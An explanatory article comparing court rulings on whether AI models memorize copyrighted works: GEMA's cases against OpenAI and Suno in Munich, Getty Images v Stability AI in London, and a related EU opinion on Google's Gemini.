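GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and don't store individual texts, and that users are responsible for the outputs because their prompts cause them. The Munich Regional Court disagreed in its ruling of November 11, 2025 (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics with few or no changes. The court concluded that the model had memorized them, although it did not know exactly what was in the training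 data.

This is the same reasoning as in the study of email addresses. A song's title reveals almost none of its chorus, so the words had to come from somewhere other than the prompt. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court considered the songs too long and complex for the output to match them by coincidence. Inferring that the lyrics came from training also requires that no search tool had put them into the context. The court also accepted that a user who provokes an output may become responsible for it. Someone who pastes in half a song and asks for the rest might be an example.

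On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music-generating model. Suno accepted that it had trained on the six compositions at issue, so the dispute was over what the model had kept. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) describes prompts that gave a song's title, lyrics and musical style. GEMA repeated each prompt 4 to 176 times and documented the closest matches. Suno blamed complex prompting, but the court found the prompts simple and open-ended, and attributed the outputs to the model's training data and design. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the work.

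Repeating a prompt is a fair way to find outputs that a model rarely produces, but picking the closest match from 176 outputs also makes an accidental resemblance more likely. Repeating the test with comparable songs that Suno had never trained on would show how large this effect is.

The High Court in London had reached a different result on November 4, 2025, in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court still had to decide whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy". The judge held that "the exposure of model weights to infringing copies" was not enough to make it one (quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights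 from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) also quotes the judge's finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because what a model retains varies from work to work. One model may hold nine song lyrics while another holds none of the photographs in a different case. The judge also described Stable Diffusion's weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features. This would be misleading as a general account of models, because a learned pattern can be detailed enough to reproduce a whole novel.

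None of the three disputes had reached a final ruling by August 2026. The OpenAI judgment was under appeal, and Suno could still appeal. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports on a related case about Google's Gemini, in which an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in a non-binding opinion that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright.

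Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal on November 10, 2026. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. If the court agrees, a claimant in England might succeed without showing that the weights retained anything from the work. The Munich court, by contrast, based its finding about the models on what they could reproduce.
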